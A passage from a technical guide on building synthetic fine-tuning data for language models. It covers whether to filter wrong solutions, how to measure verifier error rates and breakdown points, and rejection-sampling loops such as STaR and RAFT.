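| MBPP, short Python programs | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | none available | 16% | 36% |

Students trained on the wrong solutions scored higher than those trained on human ones on all three tests where both existed. Style seems to explain much of the difference. When the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrased the human solutions for MATH without changing the mathematics, the small student's score rose from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter student's score rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached when trained on the model's own correct solutions.

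A filter chooses between correct and incorrect samples from one generator, so the human solutions aren't relevant to deciding whether to filter. Fine-tuning on the correct samples gave better results than fine-tuning on the incorrect ones in three of four tests. In Countdown, which asks the model to reach a target number using three or four given numbers, it more than doubled the score.

On GSM8K, the exception, the wrong and right solutions covered different mixes of problems. The generator rarely failed there, so the researchers found only 594 problems with a wrong solution. They compared these with 594 right solutions to randomly chosen problems, which were probably easier. On MBPP, the two sets shared only 250 of their 354 problems. Each score in the table is the best that the student reached at any point in training, which inflates all of them. On MATH, training on wrong solutions beat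 training on human ones by ten problems out of 500.

### How this fits with the averaging argument

The averaging argument says that a model drifts toward the mean reward of its data. Suppose the student's success rate is $s$, a share $g$ of the pool is right, and training moves the student a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the pool. With a perfect filter, the target becomes 1, but the fraction may fall to some smaller $\beta$ because fewer samples remain. The two results are

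$$\text{all samples: } s+\alpha(g-s) \qquad \text{right samples only: } s+\beta(1-s)$$

and the filter wins when

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha} > \frac{g-s}{1-s}$$

If a student with a 20% success rate learns from a generator that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.875, so filtering helps only if the smaller set moves the student at least 87.5% as far as the full set does. With a generator that is right half the time, 37.5% is enough. If the generator is no better than the student, the right-hand side is zero or less, and any progress on the filtered set beats training on everything. Filtering therefore has little benefit when the generator is strong, and a modest loss of data can cancel that benefit.

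This can't explain the result of Mahdavi and colleagues, whose pool was only 31% right. A sample can probably teach more than its overall reward suggests, as with the failed software runs that Slinko and colleagues used. If a fifth of the samples in a pool are wrong and a tenth of the steps in each wrong sample are faulty, only 2% of all steps are faulty. *Shape of Thought* reports that six of ten wrong maths solutions had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed. Sorting by final answer had therefore not separated sound reasoning from unsound reasoning very well.

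Mahdavi and colleagues also tried repairing the failures. A second model, which had the reference solution, cut each stalled attempt back to its last constructive paragraph and added a hint, and the generator continued from there. After some cleaning, this gave 2,009 samples. The student trained on them reached 64.4% on AIME and 1.15 on proofs, higher than with either the full set or the filtered one. The gain may come partly from the sound reasoning at the start of failed attempts and partly from the choice of problems, since the repaired set covers many that the generator couldn't solve unaided.

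A correctness filter shifts the mix of problems toward easy ones. If the generator solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the hard problems make up only 10% of the samples left after filtering. More attempts per problem don't change that share, but they make it possible to correct it by keeping one right solution per problem. With 16 attempts each, about 81% of the hard problems have at least one right solution, so this raises their share to 45%. Toshniwal and colleagues use a similar method, called fair downsampling, which represents all questions as equally as possible.

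Losing the hard problems matters because they seem to be the most useful. Guha and colleagues saw no gain from filtering answers, but selecting questions that a model rated as hard, or that drew long responses, improved average scores by 4% for maths and 6% for code over random selection. In the agent experiments, selecting tasks with long GPT-5 responses raised the average from 14.1% to 17.4%. Losing hard problems also means losing long attempts. In *Hint Tuning*, the standard deviation of sample length fell from about 36,300 tokens in the full set to 8,300 among the correct samples. A filter can therefore raise the mean reward of a pool while removing the examples the student most needs to practise.

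### The kind of error

Training on solutions with no sound steps lowers accuracy. *Shape of Thought* had the 27-billion-parameter model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones. The small Gemma student scored 12% on MATH before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 23% when none of the solutions were flawed, 18% when a quarter were, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were.

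Flaws in a quarter of the samples thus removed much of the benefit, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues found that SFT tolerated 20% wrong or mismatched samples. Set size may explain some of the difference. The MATH training set has 7,500 problems, and *Shape of Thought* used at most one solution of each kind per problem. Toshniwal and colleagues had at least 64,000 samples for 6,500 problems, so most bad samples came with several good ones for the same problem. The type of error also matters. *Shape of Thought* cites earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerated many isolated errors but were sensitive to even a few logical errors that spoil all the later steps.

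Misra and colleagues inserted errors at known places in solutions, which makes their results easier to interpret. Errors in the first equation hurt the model more than errors in the last. Solutions with sound reasoning but a wrong final answer did the most harm, and those with faulty reasoning but the right answer did the least.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found something similar with a more extreme kind of corruption. They trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using samples that contained a record of a search followed by the path. Models trained on search records swapped in from other mazes, and so irrelevant to the problem, found paths about as well as models trained on correct records, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. These were small models on one formal task, so the result may not carry over to written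 reasoning. But both experiments suggest that when a test scores only the final answer, wrong answers in the training data do more harm than bad reasoning. They give little support for leaving bad reasoning in the data when a developer needs the reasoning itself to be sound.

Some samples are bad even though their answers are fine. *AceMath* (2024) reports that adding 500,000 low-quality samples to a million synthetic ones made the results worse. The problem was mostly in the prompts, some of which were too long, while others had been made harder with extra constraints. Removing all the synthetic samples also lowered the results, so the synthetic data was useful, but its prompts needed filtering, which a check on final answers can't do.

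### Whether later RL can repair the damage

A later RL stage may undo the harm that bad samples do, as it did on average for Misra and colleagues. They tried 361 set-ups, varying the type, location and amount of the errors. After SFT, the lowest-scoring model solved almost no problems and was 43.6 points behind the one trained on clean data. After RL, no model differed by more than 1.8 points from the one that had started from clean data. Across all the set-ups, scores after SFT and scores after RL were almost uncorrelated.

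The SFT stage still mattered, apparently because it taught the model how to lay out an answer. Without it, RL reached 35.0%. When Misra and colleagues first used SFT on eight three-line samples, each a sum with a wrong result, RL reached 69.3%, higher than the 60.7% they got after SFT on the full set of clean solutions. They think long training on detailed solutions may narrow the range of methods the model tries during RL.

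These experiments used one 1-billion-parameter model and primary-school maths, and the planted errors did not change the layout of the solutions. The RL stage also had thousands of problems with reliable answers. Anyone with such answers can easily use them to check SFT data on the same problems, so skipping the filter saves little work.

RL may get too few rewards to learn from on harder tasks, because the model has to succeed at least occasionally to earn them. Mahdavi and colleagues note that a model may never succeed on olympiad problems. In the agent experiments, RL on a model with no SFT raised its average only from 2.7% to 3.6%. After SFT raised the same model's average to 15.1%, RL raised it further to 21.7%.

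RL may also fix only what it rewards. In the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded only the path. RL raised the share of correct paths, but the search records became no more valid, and in some cases less valid.

### A decision procedure

The developer should first compare the generator and the student on the same prompts. If the generator is no better, as with both invented pools of maths solutions, the developer should filter or weight the samples, because training on all of them won't improve the student on average. If the generator is much better, unfiltered data will probably help, and filtering is worthwhile only if it improves the student enough to justify the extra work. However, a high score doesn't guarantee that a generator will be a good teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five generators that Raoof and colleagues compared, but the student trained on its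 data averaged 11.9%, while the student trained on data from the older GLM-4.7 averaged 18.2%.

The next factor is the share of wrong samples. Up to about 20% may be harmless with a strong generator, tens of thousands of samples and several solutions per problem. That figure comes from one study of competition maths, so it's a reason to run a trial before filtering, not a general threshold. A small pool with one solution per problem calls for more caution. When most samples are wrong, filtering may give the same result with much less training, as it did with the 768 attempts.

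The developer should then read a few dozen failed samples. Mistakes late in otherwise sound reasoning are mostly tolerable. The case for filtering is stronger if the samples invent facts, take a wrong approach from the first line, or give an answer that contradicts good reasoning. It is also stronger for tasks like Countdown, where only an exact sequence of steps works. Listing the problems that filtering would leave with no samples also helps. If these are mainly the hard problems, the developer can generate more attempts at them or repair the failed samples before discarding anything.

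The cost of the verifier matters mostly when no reference answers exist, because a program that compares final answers costs almost nothing to run. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per judgement, a judge model would score 100,000 short samples for under $1,000, though long agent runs would cost more. The judge's mistakes can matter more than its fees, since about two in five of the solutions that the filters in *OpenMathInstruct-2* rejected were sound. For agents, a filter that requires a minimum number of turns is free and worth trying first.

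If the answer is still unclear, a small trial can settle it. The developer trains one copy of the student on, say, 10,000 samples that passed the filter, a second on 10,000 drawn at random from the whole pool, and a third on 10,000 passing samples with the same mix of problems as the random set. Toshniwal and colleagues match two sets this way, with the same questions and the same number of solutions to each. If the matched set beats the random one but the ordinary filtered set doesn't, the filter selects good solutions but removes too many hard problems.

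The trial needs a test large enough to detect small gains. With 500 problems and success rates near 50%, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of about 6 points either way, so the test could not reliably detect a gain of 2 points. Detecting it takes roughly 4,800 answers from each model, preferably spread over many problems and more than one training run. The compute needed for training varies a great deal with the task. Each run on 10,000 agent trajectories took Raoof and colleagues 160 GPU-hours, while Misra and colleagues needed about two for a small model and short maths solutions. If models trained on filtered and random samples of the same size perform equally well, the developer can train on the whole pool.

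## Scoring the samples and measuring the scorer's errors

Before filtering or weighting a pool, a developer has to score its samples, and every scorer makes mistakes. Two numbers describe a verifier that accepts or rejects samples: $\phi$ (phi), the share of correct samples it keeps, and $\psi$ (psi), the share of wrong samples it keeps. A perfect verifier has $\phi=1$ and $\psi=0$. One that accepts samples at random has $\phi=\psi$, so it shrinks the pool without reducing the proportion of wrong samples.

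### Why judging can be easier than producing

A model can often generate a correct answer without being able to identify it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, five numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space. The model produced up to 50 candidate answers for each matrix. With 50 candidates, the one it rated most likely was within 1% of the truth for only 19.2% of matrices, but at least one candidate was that close for 60.4%. The model's selection was no more accurate than when it produced a single candidate, which was correct for 20.2% of matrices. A verifier with access to the true eigenvalues could therefore triple the accuracy of the training data without changing the generator.

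In that case an answer key supplies the extra information from outside. It's less obvious why a reward model should help when it learns from the same data as the policy, because processing data can't add information to it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and proves that, under idealised assumptions, training a policy directly on people's preferences gives the same result as first fitting a reward model to those preferences and then optimising the policy against it. The proof requires exact optimisation and equally expressive families of policies and reward models.

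Their experiments on summarising text gave a different result. Both the offline and online versions used the same training method, which raises the probability of a preferred summary relative to a rejected one. The offline version trained on the original labelled pairs. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the same labelled pairs picked the best and the worst. The online version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries.

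Swamy and colleagues explain this by a generation-verification gap. For many tasks, the rule that recognises a good output is simpler than the rule that produces one, and neural networks seem to learn simple rules from fewer examples. Training against a simple reward then restricts the search to policies that are best under some simple reward. They tested this in several ways:

- If judging is simpler, a small reward model should be enough. One much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.
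- Two-word summaries leave little to plan, so producing them should be about as simple as judging them. The online advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point at most.
- ROUGE-L scores a summary by the words it shares, in order, with a reference summary. A judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could simply write it out. The online advantage disappeared.

With ordinary summaries and human preferences, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which suggests that extra samples alone don't explain the gap. These results come from one kind of task and one family of fairly small models, and the two-word test used GPT-4o's preferences instead of human ones. Still, they suggest that a labelled set may be large enough to train a useful scorer even when it is too small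 to train a good policy.

### Kinds of verifier and their usual mistakes

| Verifier | What it needs | Cost per sample | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | A reference answer | Almost nothing | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form |
| Test suite | Tests and a safe place to run code | One run of the program | Accepts faulty programs that the tests don't catch |
| Reward model | Labelled samples to learn from | One pass through a model | Depends on the cut-off score |
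| Judge model | Instructions, ideally a reference answer | A written assessment | Accepts wrong answers |
| The model's own likelihood | Nothing | Almost nothing | Prefers familiar text, right or wrong |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used answer checkers for maths. More than 99% of the answers they passed were right, but on average they passed only 86% of right answers. That fell to 78% on a harder dataset and below 60% on general science, where equivalent answers can be written differently, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The checkers also rejected more right answers when a stronger model generated them. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested a rule-based checker on 50,000 answers that a Gemini model had judged correct. The checker passed only 22.2% of them, while a model trained as a verifier passed 78.7%.

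A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Rejecting correct answers shrinks the kept set and favours plain formats, though it doesn't add errors. A developer who sees a low pass rate should read some rejected samples before blaming the generator.

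Test suites usually err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the tests that come with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected. Only about half of those accepted programs were wrong on inspection. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that the real bugs cluster in tasks that a developer can identify without running any training. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false passes. Having a model write more tests is risky, though. In one audit of code-repair tasks, 61.9% of model-written tests were defective and rejected even the reference fix.

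Judge models can assess work that has no single right answer, but they tend to be lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 competition maths problems in which a judge model accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based check accepted no wrong solutions and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges also accept meaningless answers. Huang and colleagues fooled a small maths model with empty symbols, such as a lone bracket, in 44.4% of attempts. Verifiers that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. A simple rule can remove empty and garbled samples before the judge scores them.

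Huang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by sending a judge only the answers that the rule-based check had rejected. The share of right answers accepted rose by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still right. In online RL, the combination raised the average maths score from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. With a fixed pool, the judge runs only once per rejected sample, and the samples can't adapt to its weaknesses the way a model can when it over-fits to a learned reward during training.

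A reward model usually returns a graded score, so the developer chooses the cut-off. A higher cut-off rejects more wrong samples but also more right ones. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong solutions in that test were artificially corrupted, so natural mistakes might be harder to catch.

The model's own likelihood takes the least extra compute to use as a score because generation already computes it, but it failed on the 50 candidates in the eigenvalue test. Agreement between samples also needs no answer key, but it becomes unreliable on hard problems. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model's most common answer was wrong for 26% of the 500 competition problems and 73% of questions from the 2024 AIME.

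### How many mistakes a filter can tolerate

Feng and colleagues prove how good a verifier has to be in a simple setting. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, which form two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A generator assigns each input a label and is wrong with probability $p$. The verifier keeps a share $\phi$ of the right labels and $\psi$ of the wrong ones, deciding on each sample independently, and a linear classifier trains on what remains. The result is for unlimited data. If $p$ is below the breakdown point

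$$p^\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

the trained classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every input. If $p$ is above it, the two agree on none.

The formula has a simple meaning. Out of the whole pool, the filter keeps a share $(1-p)\phi$ of right samples and a share $p\psi$ of wrong ones. The right samples are the majority of what is kept when

$$(1-p)\phi > p\psi \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{\phi}{\phi+\psi} = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

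which is the condition in the theorem. A majority is enough because there are only two labels, so a wrong label is the exact opposite of the right one and cancels it. Whatever is left after the cancelling points the classifier in the direction of the majority, and unlimited data removes the random noise. If wrong labels are the majority, the classifier learns the two classes the wrong way round, which is why its accuracy drops to zero rather than to one half.

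A verifier that keeps 90% of right samples and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of $1/(1+0.3/0.9)=0.75$. If half of the pool is wrong, the right samples it keeps make up 45% of the pool and the wrong ones 15%, so 75% of the kept set is right. If 80% of the pool is wrong, those shares become 18% and 24%, so only about 43% of the kept set is right. In both cases, the verifier multiplies the ratio of right to wrong samples by $\phi/\psi=3$, from 1:1 to 3:1 and from 1:4 to 3:4.

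Only this ratio affects how clean the kept set is, while $\phi$ alone sets how many right samples survive. The maths verifiers above show the difference:

| Verifier | $\phi$ | $\psi$ | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer check | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge model | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The reward model rejects far more correct samples than the judge, but its breakdown point is much higher. If new samples are easy to generate, a strict verifier is usually the better choice, even if it rejects many correct ones. The three were tested on different samples, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them.

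Feng and colleagues' theorem and the average-reward estimate seem to conflict because they assume different ways of answering. The theorem's classifier always gives the label it assigns the higher probability, so training labels that are 75% right work as well as labels that are all right. A language model that samples from its probabilities also reproduces the wrong answers, so if it copies a 75%-right set, it will be right 75% of the time, as the average-reward estimate predicts. Even for a language model that always gives its most likely answer, the two-label case is only a rough guide. Wrong answers to a maths problem may be scattered over many values, so the right one can be the most common with well under half of the samples, but the wrong answers may also all come from the same tempting mistake.

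Filtering therefore improves average accuracy whenever $\phi>\psi$, even past the breakdown point. In the example with 80% wrong samples, a language model that copied the kept set would be right 43% of the time, up from the pool's 20%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same condition for online RL, where a sample's reward counts relative to other samples for the same prompt. If $\phi-\psi$ is zero or negative, more compute won't help and may make the model worse. If it is positive, the scorer's errors mostly slow learning down, although accepting wrong samples tends to do more harm than rejecting right ones.

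### The breakdown point in experiments

Feng and colleagues tested the theory outside two-label problems by returning to eigenvalue prediction. Their generator had learned from 200,000 correct examples, and they trained new models from scratch on between 1 million and 10 million of its predictions. A perfect verifier kept only predictions within 1% of the truth. Noisier verifiers kept all of these, which left $\phi$ at 1, and a fixed share of the others, which set $\psi$ directly.

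Without verification, even 10 million samples produced a model worse than the generator. With the perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Between these extremes, accuracy rose steadily with the breakdown point, and at 10 million samples the new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem predicts. The match looks loose, since a generator that is right 20.2% of the time has an error rate of about 80%. The results support the ranking of verifiers better than they support the predicted threshold.

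Verified data can still harm a model that is already stronger than the generator. In another test, with a looser tolerance of 2%, the generator was right 66% of the time. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 93% accuracy on a million of the generator's answers, and its accuracy fell to between 76% and 87%, depending on how they selected the answers.

The second experiment used news summaries, where no answer is simply right or wrong. The generator was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on an eighth of a dataset of about 307,000 articles with professional summaries. It then summarised every article, and three selectors chose which summaries to keep:

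- The first compared each summary with the professional one by word overlap, which was also the test measure. The best eighth of the summaries trained a better model than the full set of professional summaries did.
- The second was the generator itself, which kept the summaries it found most probable. The model trained on these was better than the generator.
- The third was Llama-3, fine-tuned to write better summaries than the generator and used in the same way. Its selection was about as good as a random one.

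Feng and colleagues extended $\phi$ and $\psi$ to graded scores by counting a summary with a score of 0.4 as 40% right and 60% wrong. The breakdown points calculated this way predicted the order of the three selectors, so a developer could have spotted the poor one before any training. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 preferred easy-to-learn samples, while Llama-3's preferences depended less on differences in quality among another model's summaries. The generator's success doesn't mean that a model can improve without new material, because it chose among many articles that it had not trained on. Llama-3 only measured how probable each text was, and it might have done better as a judge with instructions to look for errors.

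When the verifier is weak, training on more selected data can make a model worse. In simulations with linear classifiers, a classifier trained on one weak verifier's selections did best at around 10,000 samples and got worse with more. More samples reduce random noise but not the verifier's consistent mistakes.

### What the verifier teaches over many rounds

If the trained model becomes the next generator, those consistent mistakes have more time to act. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this for linear regression. Their verifier has its own belief about the true parameters, $\theta_c$, and accepts a synthetic data point if it lies close enough to what that belief predicts. After each round, a new model trains only on the accepted points. Yi and colleagues prove an upper limit, $B_k$, on the expected squared distance between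 the model's parameters and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds. The limit starts at the first model's expected squared distance, and each further round changes it to

$$B_{k+1} = \rho^2 B_k + \frac{\rho\, d\, \sigma^2}{n_k}$$

Here $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $n_k$ is the number of accepted samples per direction in round $k$. The factor $\rho^2$ shrinks the previous round's distance, and the last term goes to zero if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The model therefore converges to the verifier's belief, whether or not that belief is correct. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

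For example, suppose the true slope of a line is 2, the verifier's estimate is 1.9, and the first model's slope is 2.2. If each round halves the distance to 1.9 and noise is negligible, the slope goes to 2.05, 1.975, 1.94 and so on, approaching 1.9. The error falls from 0.2 to 0.025 in two rounds, then rises towards 0.1. If the first model's slope were 2.05, its error would eventually double. The model would keep improving only if the verifier were unbiased, with an estimate of 2.

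Without a verifier there is no such pull. Even one round of filtering with a verifier adds some of the verifier's bias while removing random error, so filtering helps most when the first model is noisy and the verifier is nearly right. In this analysis the benefit changes gradually with the verifier's bias, whereas in Feng and colleagues' theorem it changes suddenly.

Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in neural networks. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds, each time keeping the 10% of its images that a second network, the verifier, rated most realistic. The final generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, image quality got much worse. The verifier had been trained on the 60,000 real digits,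 so its filtering passed on information from images the generator was never trained on. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real digits, progress stopped early or reversed.

They also retrained a 135-million-parameter language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping only the one-eighth that overlapped most with human summaries. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while those of a model trained without the filter stayed near their starting point. The theorem doesn't carry over exactly, because language has no single true set of parameters as linear regression does, but it still gives a reason to fix the verifier's consistent mistakes before a second round.

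### Measuring the error rates by hand

To measure $\phi$ and $\psi$, a developer draws a random subset of the pool and labels each sample right or wrong without looking at the verifier's verdict. Suppose 200 of 400 samples are right, and the verifier accepted 180 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. Then $\phi=0.9$, $\psi=0.3$ and the estimated breakdown point is 0.75, with a 95% range of roughly 0.71 to 0.79. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from $\psi$, so further labelling should concentrate on wrong samples.

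The two rates also reveal the quality of the whole pool. If the verifier accepts a share $a$ of all samples and a share $s$ is truly right, then $a=\phi s+\psi(1-s)$, and so

$$s = \frac{a-\psi}{\phi-\psi}$$

With the rates above, a pool in which the verifier accepts 60% of samples is 50% right, and one in which it accepts 42% is only 20% right. Treating the acceptance rate as the share of correct samples would make the second pool look about twice as good as it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and give confidence intervals for it. In one of their examples, a judge with these rates accepts 30% of samples, where the estimate is zero and can't go lower, and it takes about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than 10 points. By the same variance formula, a pool that is half right needs about 640 labels.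 They suggest starting with around ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide which kind to label next.

Labelling some of the accepted samples is enough to estimate what share of the kept set is correct. With 200 labels, an estimate of 75% has a margin of error of 6 percentage points either way. Labelling only accepted samples doesn't show how many correct samples the filter rejected, or whether those were the hard ones.

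A strong model can do much of the labelling if people first check its accuracy. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare responses with reference answers, and on 1,000 examples its agreement with human annotators was nearly perfect, with a kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that an initial manual check of several maths checkers on a small set of problems ruled out two of them.

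Error rates measured on one pool may be wrong for another. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions without reference answers. Judges recognised correct solutions less often on hard problems and missed more errors when the generator was stronger. According to Gupta and Joshi, one judge in this work rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones, so $\psi$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. With $\phi$ at 0.9, the breakdown point would fall from 0.74 to 0.52. A strong generator makes fewer mistakes, so its pool may still be better, but a weak generator gains more from filtering. Filtering with GPT-4o as the judge narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B by 75.7%.

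The developer should therefore measure the scorer's error rates again for each new generator, separately for easy and hard problems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections based on small labelled sets can be unstable, and that using the same labelled set for several models can give misleading results when the judge's error rates differ between them.

The check's error rates also depend on what counts as "right". The check makes no mistakes on the invented maths pools when only the final answer matters. If the goal is sound reasoning, 70% of the model's own solutions are wrong and the check accepts two-sevenths of those, so $\psi$ is 0.29. For the weaker generator, $\psi$ is 0.125.

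An average also doesn't show which kinds of error get through. A $\psi$ of 0.3 might mean that the verifier accepts three in ten of every kind of wrong solution, or that it accepts every solution that cancels the sixes in $\frac{16}{64}$ and rejects most other wrong solutions. In the second case, the kept set consistently teaches the model one bad method. Sorting the accepted wrong samples by type of mistake takes little extra time once someone has labelled them, and a separate rule can often remove a recurring mistake.

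## Keeping only the good samples, and repeating the cycle

The simplest way to use the scores is to discard the poor samples and run ordinary SFT on the rest. Papers on language models often call this rejection sampling, a term from statistics. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes it as one of the most common methods for fine-tuning on preferences and one of the worst documented, with no standard implementation. Developers must choose how many samples to draw, which ones to keep, which model to train and how often to repeat the process.

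### One round of filtering

A round has four steps:

1. The current model writes $K$ samples for each prompt.
2. A verifier scores every sample.
3. A selection rule keeps some of them.
4. SFT on the kept samples produces a new model, which writes the samples for the next round.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the usual rule keeps the samples that score 1. Let $s(x)$ be the model's pass rate on prompt $x$. A model that copied the kept samples perfectly would have the distribution

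$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{s(x)}$$

Samples that fail disappear, and each sample that passes becomes $1/s(x)$ times as likely. For the invented pools of maths solutions, the final-answer check has this effect:

| Kind of solution | Model's own pool | After filtering | Weaker generator's pool | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 30% | 60% | 20% | 67% |
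| Right answer through a faulty step | 20% | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Wrong answer | 50% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Filtering the model's own pool raises the share of right answers from 50% to 100%. The share of solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step rises from 20% to 40%, and the share of careful solutions rises from 30% to 60%, so the ratio of careful to faulty solutions stays at 3 to 2. If training made the model's output match the filtered pool exactly, another round would change nothing, because every solution would already pass the check. Real training moves the output only part of the way toward the filtered pool in each round. If it covers half the remaining distance each time, faulty solutions make up 30% of the output after one round and 35% after two.

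Further rounds can still help in practice, because training on some problems improves the model on others. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 2% of the time. With 32 attempts, it has a 48% chance of finding at least one solution. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on the hard one to 5%, that chance rises to 81% in the next round. A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training set.

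### STaR and lucky guesses

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loop to teach a language model to reason in writing. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote one solution to each problem, choosing likely tokens instead of sampling widely. The researchers kept the solutions with right answers, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them and repeated the process until results stopped improving. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.6% to 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer without reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math problems, rose from 3.1% to 10.1%.

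The loop stalls once the model stops solving new training problems. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer to each failed problem and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. This step, which they call rationalisation, raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5% but added only 0.6 points on GSM8K. It can also produce plausible reasoning for an answer the model could not have derived. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) report that rationalisation substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning in preliminary experiments. The hints that Mahdavi and colleagues added to failed proofs are a more cautious version of the same idea, since the generator still has to finish the solution.

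On multiple-choice questions, many lucky guesses pass the filter. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. If GPT-J answered some questions reliably and guessed at random on the rest, its starting accuracy of 36.6% would mean that it answered about 21% reliably and guessed another 16% correctly. Lucky guesses would then make up 43% of the first training set. On yes-or-no questions, a model that answered 21% reliably and guessed the rest would get 60% right, and about two-thirds of those correct answers would be lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues list such questions as a limitation of the method. Long sums have so many possible answers that a random guess is rarely right.

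Drawing more samples per question makes it more likely that at least one reaches the right answer by luck. If the model can only guess, with a 20% chance of being right each time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of including a right answer. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly as an alternative to rationalisation, and it consistently produced worse models. They attribute this to the larger number of right answers with bad reasoning. For the same reason, when only a few solutions to a very hard problem pass, they deserve more suspicion than passing solutions to an easy one.

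Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, changed the selection rule to guard against luck. They trained agents that could search for information, answer from memory or mark an answer as uncertain, with a small penalty for each search. Suppose an agent attempts a question eight times. It guesses four times and is right once, and it searches four times and is right three times, with a penalty of 0.1 per search. The lucky guess scores highest, at 1.0 against 0.9 for a successful search, but guessing averages only 0.25 and searching averages 0.65. Their rule first picks the sequence of actions with the best average score, if that average exceeds a threshold, and then keeps the best attempt that used that sequence. The trained agents became better at deciding when to search, though that result reflects the whole method and not only this rule.

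Striking out the sixes in $\frac{16}{64}$ gives the right answer, $\frac{1}{4}$, every time, so averaging within that problem would not remove the trick. Averaging over many different problems would, because the trick can fail on other fractions. Striking out the threes in $\frac{13}{39}$, for example, gives $\frac{1}{9}$ when the answer is $\frac{1}{3}$.

### Best-of-n or a threshold

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, applied the loop to chatbot responses, which a reward model can grade but an answer key can't. In each round, LLaMA-7B wrote $K$ responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring response to each, which is best-of-$n$ selection with $n = K$. Training raised the model's average reward from 0.77 to 2.18 with 8 responses per prompt, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32.

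The gains shrink because each extra sample is less likely to beat the best one so far. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 8 samples is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 32 is 2.07. Four times as many samples give only about one and a half times the improvement. Repeating the loop can take the model further, since each round starts from a better average. RAFT needed fewer rounds with a larger $K$, about 10 to 12 with 16 or 32 responses compared with 15 to 18 with 8. Total training time still rose, from 5 hours with 8 responses to about 7 with 32.

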